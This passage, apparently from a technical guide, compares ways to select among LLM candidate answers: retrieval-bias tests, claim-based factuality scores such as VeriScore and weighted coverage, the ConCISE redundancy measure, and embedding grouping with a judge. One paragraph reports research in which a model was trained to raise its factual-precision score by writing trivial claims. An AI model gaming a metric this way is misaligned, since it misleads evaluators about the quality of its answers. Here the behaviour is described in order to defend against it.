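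Having a language model rephrase the query reduced the average t-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. But a t-statistic can fall because the scores have become noisier, even if the average preference is unchanged. With 200 pairs, an average score difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give a t-statistic of 7.1. Doubling the standard deviation halves it to 3.5.

The researchers therefore also measured how strongly the scores correlated with each feature. In the table, a negative number means that rewriting weakened the correlation.

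| New query | Document length | Word matches | Answer position | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrased query | −10% | +7% | +373% | +112% |
| Invented answer passage (HyDE) | −56% | −20% | +2% | +59% |
| Original query plus invented passage (Query2Doc) | −48% | −36% | +55% | +13% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rephrasing mostly masked the biases by adding noise, while the invented passages made the retrievers less sensitive to some of them. But noise normally weakens a correlation, so it can't be the only cause of the increases. Rephrasing probably also changed what the retrievers responded to. The largest percentage changes are relative to small correlations, 0.11 for position and 0.21 for repetition.

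Fayyaz and colleagues' hardest test, in which the short document lacks the answer, supports the distinction between masking and removing a bias. Rephrasing raised the accuracy of CoCoDR, one of the retrievers, only from 2.0% to 3.6%, while HyDE raised it to 20.0%. Training the passage-writing model on the source document raised it further, to 26.0%, but that gave the model access to text containing the answer.

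A selector may therefore work better if its reference is a full answer instead of a short note. A smaller t-statistic isn't enough to confirm this, so the developer should also check that the within-prompt correlation with length has fallen and that padding changes fewer choices.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Splitting an answer into claims removes thanks and reassurance, because they state no facts. The developer can then match the claims to those in a reference or check each one against a source. Matching depends on consistent splitting, and Aksoy and colleagues found that splitting was inconsistent when they compared documents with themselves.

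*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the checking approach. A language model extracts the verifiable claims from each sentence of the answer, using nearby sentences to work out what words such as "it" refer to. The method then searches Google for each claim, and another model decides whether the results support it. A shop could search its own policy pages instead. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs this measure with GPT-5.

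The simplest score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, but it tends to favour short answers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. Counting supported claims instead favours longer answers, because they can contain more of them.

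VeriScore combines precision with an estimate of coverage. If an answer makes |*C*| claims and *S* of them are supported, then

$$P=\frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right), \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for full coverage. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that type of prompt. The score is zero if no claim is supported.

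This makes the target depend on how much the models usually write. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while an earlier version averaged 16.0 sentences and scored 56.0. The paper attributes the lower score to the shorter answers' lower recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects *K* as a poor estimate of how many claims an answer needs. It instead reports the number of supported claims, which rewards length even more directly, but adds a separate check for helpfulness.

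Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure coverage against a list of facts that the answer should contain. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined into a weight *w_k*. Coverage is then

$$R_w=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *c_k* is 1 if the answer includes fact *k* and 0 if it doesn't.

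Suppose a shop's policy has four main facts about returning a kettle, each with weight 1, and one minor fact with weight 0.5. The last three columns combine precision with each measure of coverage, using the same formula as F₁@*K*.

| Answer | Supported claims | *K* = 8 | *K* = 4 | Weighted facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four main facts | 4 of 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Four main facts plus thanks | 4 of 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
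| All five facts plus three unsupported claims | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Two main facts plus six trivial truths | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

For the concise answer, precision is 1 and coverage with a *K* of 8 is 4/8, so the score is 2(1)(0.5)/1.5 = 0.67. Adding thanks does not change the score. But an answer that omits half of the main facts gets a perfect score by adding trivial statements such as "A kettle boils water". Lowering *K* to 4 removes the penalty on the concise answer, but the answer with trivial statements still gets a perfect score. Only scoring with the weighted facts ranks that answer last.

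Models can learn to raise their factual precision scores by making trivial claims. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B to write obvious statements about people, which raised its precision on FActScore, an earlier claim-checking measure, from 54.0% to 83.0%. Their filter gives obvious claims little weight and removes any claim that another one implies. With the filter, the trivial biographies scored 36.2% and the normal ones 49.6%.

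Weighted coverage still depends on finding the right evidence. Jafari and colleagues' method found support for only 13.3% of the claims in GPT-4o-mini's biographies, while Zhao and colleagues found support for over 90% of those in GPT-4o's. The models differ, but most of this gap probably comes from how the two methods search for evidence. A verifier that misses evidence would unfairly penalise answers that add correct details. Its scores can also depend on wording. A test from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) would help detect this. It adds the phrase "the document discusses" to summaries and checks whether their scores change.

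Splitting text into claims can also lose the connection between them. Song and colleagues give the example of a victory that "solidified" a fighter's reputation. Confirming both the victory and the reputation doesn't confirm that one led to the other. In a customer reply, the condition "if you have a receipt" has to stay attached to the promise of a refund.

VeriScore is slow and requires a lot of computation. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), it needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, to check a 14-sentence answer. Checking ten such candidates one after another would take about 600 calls and searches and 17 minutes.

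### Measuring redundancy with ConCISE

Claim checking ignores thanks and reassurance but doesn't show how much of an answer they take up. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, estimate this without a reference answer. A language model writes a summary in new words, a summary made of sentences from the answer, and a version with all non-essential words removed. A second prompt checks that each keeps the meaning and the named entities. The score is the average length of the three versions divided by the length of the answer:

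$$\text{ConCISE}=\frac{|AS|+|ES|+|RW|}{3\,|A|}$$

The paper describes the terms in the numerator as differences in length, but they must be the lengths of the shortened versions, because differences would make the score rise with wordiness. If the three shortened versions of a 120-word reply have 40, 50 and 60 words, the reply scores 0.42. A score near 1 means there is little to cut.

To validate ConCISE, the researchers took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write wordier versions with the same facts. Three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between ConCISE scores and these ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on the language model used. Asking GPT to rate conciseness directly gave a correlation of −0.11. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE scores matched their choice 90% to 94% of the time.

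These results are less impressive than they look because the wordy versions were longer by design and the paper doesn't compare ConCISE with a simple word count. According to the paper, the method can also treat necessary text, such as a legal disclosure in a bank's reply, as redundant.

ConCISE could provide an estimate of how much of each answer is padding, which the regression adjustment lacked. A developer could also use it to choose between answers that contain the same correct facts. It is unsuitable for choosing between answers with different facts, because a short wrong answer can get a high score.

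### Grouping with embeddings and choosing with a judge

Even if a method removed every effect of length and tone from a similarity score, the score would measure similarity of content, which isn't evidence that an answer is true. If the shop has shortened its return period from 60 days to 30 and the reference is out of date, the selector will favour the reply that gives 60 days. Without a reference, consensus selection only finds the model's usual answer.

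Cosine similarity is also symmetric, while factual support isn't. A policy on all electrical goods supports a reply about kettles, but a policy on kettles doesn't support a reply about all electrical goods. A true reply can still be useless, for example if it explains how to return a kettle to a shop when the customer bought it online.

Since selecting by similarity often misses a correct answer already in the pool, embeddings are better used to reduce the number of answers that need a careful check. The selector groups similar candidates and passes one or two from each group to a verifier or judge. If ten candidates form three groups, checking one from each would take about 180 calls with VeriScore instead of 600. A group's size shouldn't count in its favor, because many candidates can share the same error or padding.

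A group may contain both "can refund" and "can't refund", and the only answer passed on may be wrong. The developer should therefore split groups wherever the extracted verdicts, numbers or conditions differ. For longer answers, passing on several candidates from each group further reduces the risk of losing the correct one.

A verifier should make the final choice when a program or trusted source can settle the question, as with code, calculations and refund rules. When quality also depends on completeness or clarity, a judge with a written rubric is more suitable. The judge should score correctness, coverage and tone separately, and the developer still has to test it for its own length and formatting biases. If no candidate passes the correctness check, the system should generate new ones or refer the question to a person.

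Embedding similarity is a reasonable way to make the final choice when the remaining candidates agree on every fact that matters, or when a poor choice does little harm, as with suggested titles for a draft.
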